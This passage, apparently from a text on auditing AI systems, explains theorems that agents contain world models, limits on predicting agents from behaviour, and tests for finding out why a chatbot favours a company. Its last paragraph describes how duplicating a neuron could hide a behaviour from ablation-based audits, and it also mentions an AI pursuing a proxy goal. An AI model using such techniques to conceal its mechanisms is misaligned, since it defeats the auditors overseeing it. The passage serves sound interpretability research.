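*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as δ is below ½. The limit is needed because a robot that chooses left or right by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as a perfect one, even though its choices carry no information about the door.

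Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. If a perfect agent would rather aim for one opening of the door than for three failures in a row, then P is at least (1 − P)³, so P is at least 0.318. If the agent would rather aim for two failures in a row than for one opening, then P is at most (1 − P)², so P is at most 0.382. These two choices narrow P to a range 0.064 wide.

The extended theorem also holds when the agent can't fully observe its surroundings, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the attempts it needs. The agent needs information about P only for its first step, when it chooses which alternative to pursue, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead,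 it could be optimal without information about P.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems are about how the environment changes, and they take the agent's goal as given. We can infer how often the door opens from the robot's choices only because we already know what the robot is trying to do. For the mouse in the maze, the goal was unknown, because nobody had specified whether the network should seek the cheese or the corner.

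Richens and colleagues compare their result with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its environment. Their theorem shows how to infer the model from the behaviour and the goal. An observer with only the behaviour can't infer the goal or the model without further assumptions. For example, if a mouse turns left, it may want cheese and expect to find it on the left, or it may want to avoid cheese and expect it on the right.

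The theorems also don't imply that the information sits in any particular component. A robot could pass the lever test with a routine for pulling the lever and a small table that lists "right" for every k from 0 to 11 and "left" for every k from 12 to 25. The observer would extract an estimate of 0.48, but no entry in the table contains that number. The information lies in where the entries change from "right" to "left", much as Cummins's programs can hold information in the order of their steps.

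Richens and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its choices depend on them. This is true of its activations across many goals taken together. But in any one run, the activations only need to determine the agent's next action, so an observer might not find the whole model there. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

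### Predicting an agent in new surroundings

An auditor may not need to know how a system works if she can predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how far an agent's behaviour in one environment can predict its choices in another. They assume that the agent does whatever is best according to some internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of the agent's actions in the first environment.

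In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have a certain blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone that blood pressure. Here are two models it might have of who would recover.

| | Types that already have this blood pressure | The other three types, once the drug changes theirs | Total |
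|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, treatment A | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Model 1, treatment B | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Model 2, treatment A | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Model 2, treatment B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

An AI with model 1 would choose treatment B, and one with model 2 would choose treatment A. Both models fit everything that happened before the drug. They make the same predictions for patients who already had this blood pressure, and nobody has seen what happens to other patients when their blood pressure changes.

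The auditor can sometimes rule out a choice if the new conditions were already common. Suppose 90% of patients already had this blood pressure, and the patients cured within this group made up 80% of all patients under treatment B and 30% under treatment A. Even if A cured all of the remaining 10% and B cured none of them, B would cure 80% of patients and A would cure 40%, so the AI won't choose A. Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the possibilities further. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, without learning how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

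These limits are compatible with the world-model theorem. Richens and colleagues let the observer set the agent's goals, and they recover how the original environment behaves. An agent could have a perfect model of that environment without representing whether blood pressure affects recovery or recovery affects blood pressure. It would need that causal information only if the environment changed.

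Prediction becomes harder if the AI has learned to pursue a proxy for recovery. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to recovery, the AI's observed behaviour doesn't rule out any action under the new conditions. Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour alone can never establish that an AI expects its decisions to be unfair, meaning that a person would have fared differently had they belonged to another group. An auditor can still measure unequal treatment, as researchers did by changing only the names on CVs, but she is limited in what she can conclude from it about the AI's own model of the consequences.

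Even when such an inference succeeds, the "beliefs" it identifies are only a mathematical description of the AI's choices. Bellot and colleagues do not claim that the AI's internal structure resembles the model they attribute to it.

### Tests that narrow the possibilities

Behavioural tests are most useful when the candidate mechanisms predict different results. Suppose the auditor has three explanations for why the chatbot recommends Northstar. The chatbot may have a separate score for each product, it may prefer products with long reviews, or it may have an internal state that represents Northstar and raises the score of everything Northstar makes.

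| Test | Separate scores | Preference for long reviews | State for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make all the reviews equally long | Favouritism remains | Favouritism disappears | Favouritism remains |
| Tell the chatbot that Northstar has bought a rival | No change | No change | It starts to favour the rival's products |
| Retrain it to treat Northstar's laptops fairly | Only the laptops are affected | Northstar's phones are probably affected too | Northstar's phones are probably affected too |

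Like reward devaluation in rats, news of the purchase is informative because it changes a fact that only some of the mechanisms can use.

Errors can also provide evidence about internal structure. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3 a list of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and in all three trials it correctly gave the total as 9. When the list was 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it got the total wrong in all three. They infer that GPT-3 added up the two lists in different ways, but it might have used the same method of addition and misread the second list. A later model that gets both lists right could still be using a separate method for each.

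Retraining can reveal internal differences between networks that produce the same outputs. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) compared such networks on tasks that included computing |x|, the size of a number regardless of its sign. In some networks, a single weight set the slope on both sides of zero, while networks trained from scratch generally had no such weight. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained each network towards a different slope and back, using only positive numbers, and then measured its errors on negative ones. The networks with the shared weight forgot much less.

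Lehman and Stanley found the same pattern in networks that draw pictures, including some from Picbreeder. The test can miss shared structure, because a network can lose that structure if the new slope is too far from the old one. So if an auditor retrained the chatbot on laptops and saw no change in how it treated phones, she couldn't be certain that the chatbot had never had a shared state for Northstar. She would also need permission to change the weights, which someone who can only ask questions doesn't have.

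Retraining couldn't distinguish the separate and mixed versions of the chatbot either. In the separate version, a company has its own unit. The mixed version rotates or reflects the hidden layer, so the company shares its units with other information. In a linear network, this doesn't affect how the outputs change under ordinary gradient descent, or the average error that random noise in the weights causes.

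Nonlinear networks don't generally allow such rotations, but Braun and colleagues point out that we can duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies without changing the network's output. If a single neuron carried the chatbot's favouritism, an engineer could replace it with 1,000 copies, each with a thousandth of the original's outgoing weights. The altered chatbot would answer every question in the same way as the original, but deleting one copy would remove only a thousandth of its favouritism, while deleting the original neuron would remove all of it.
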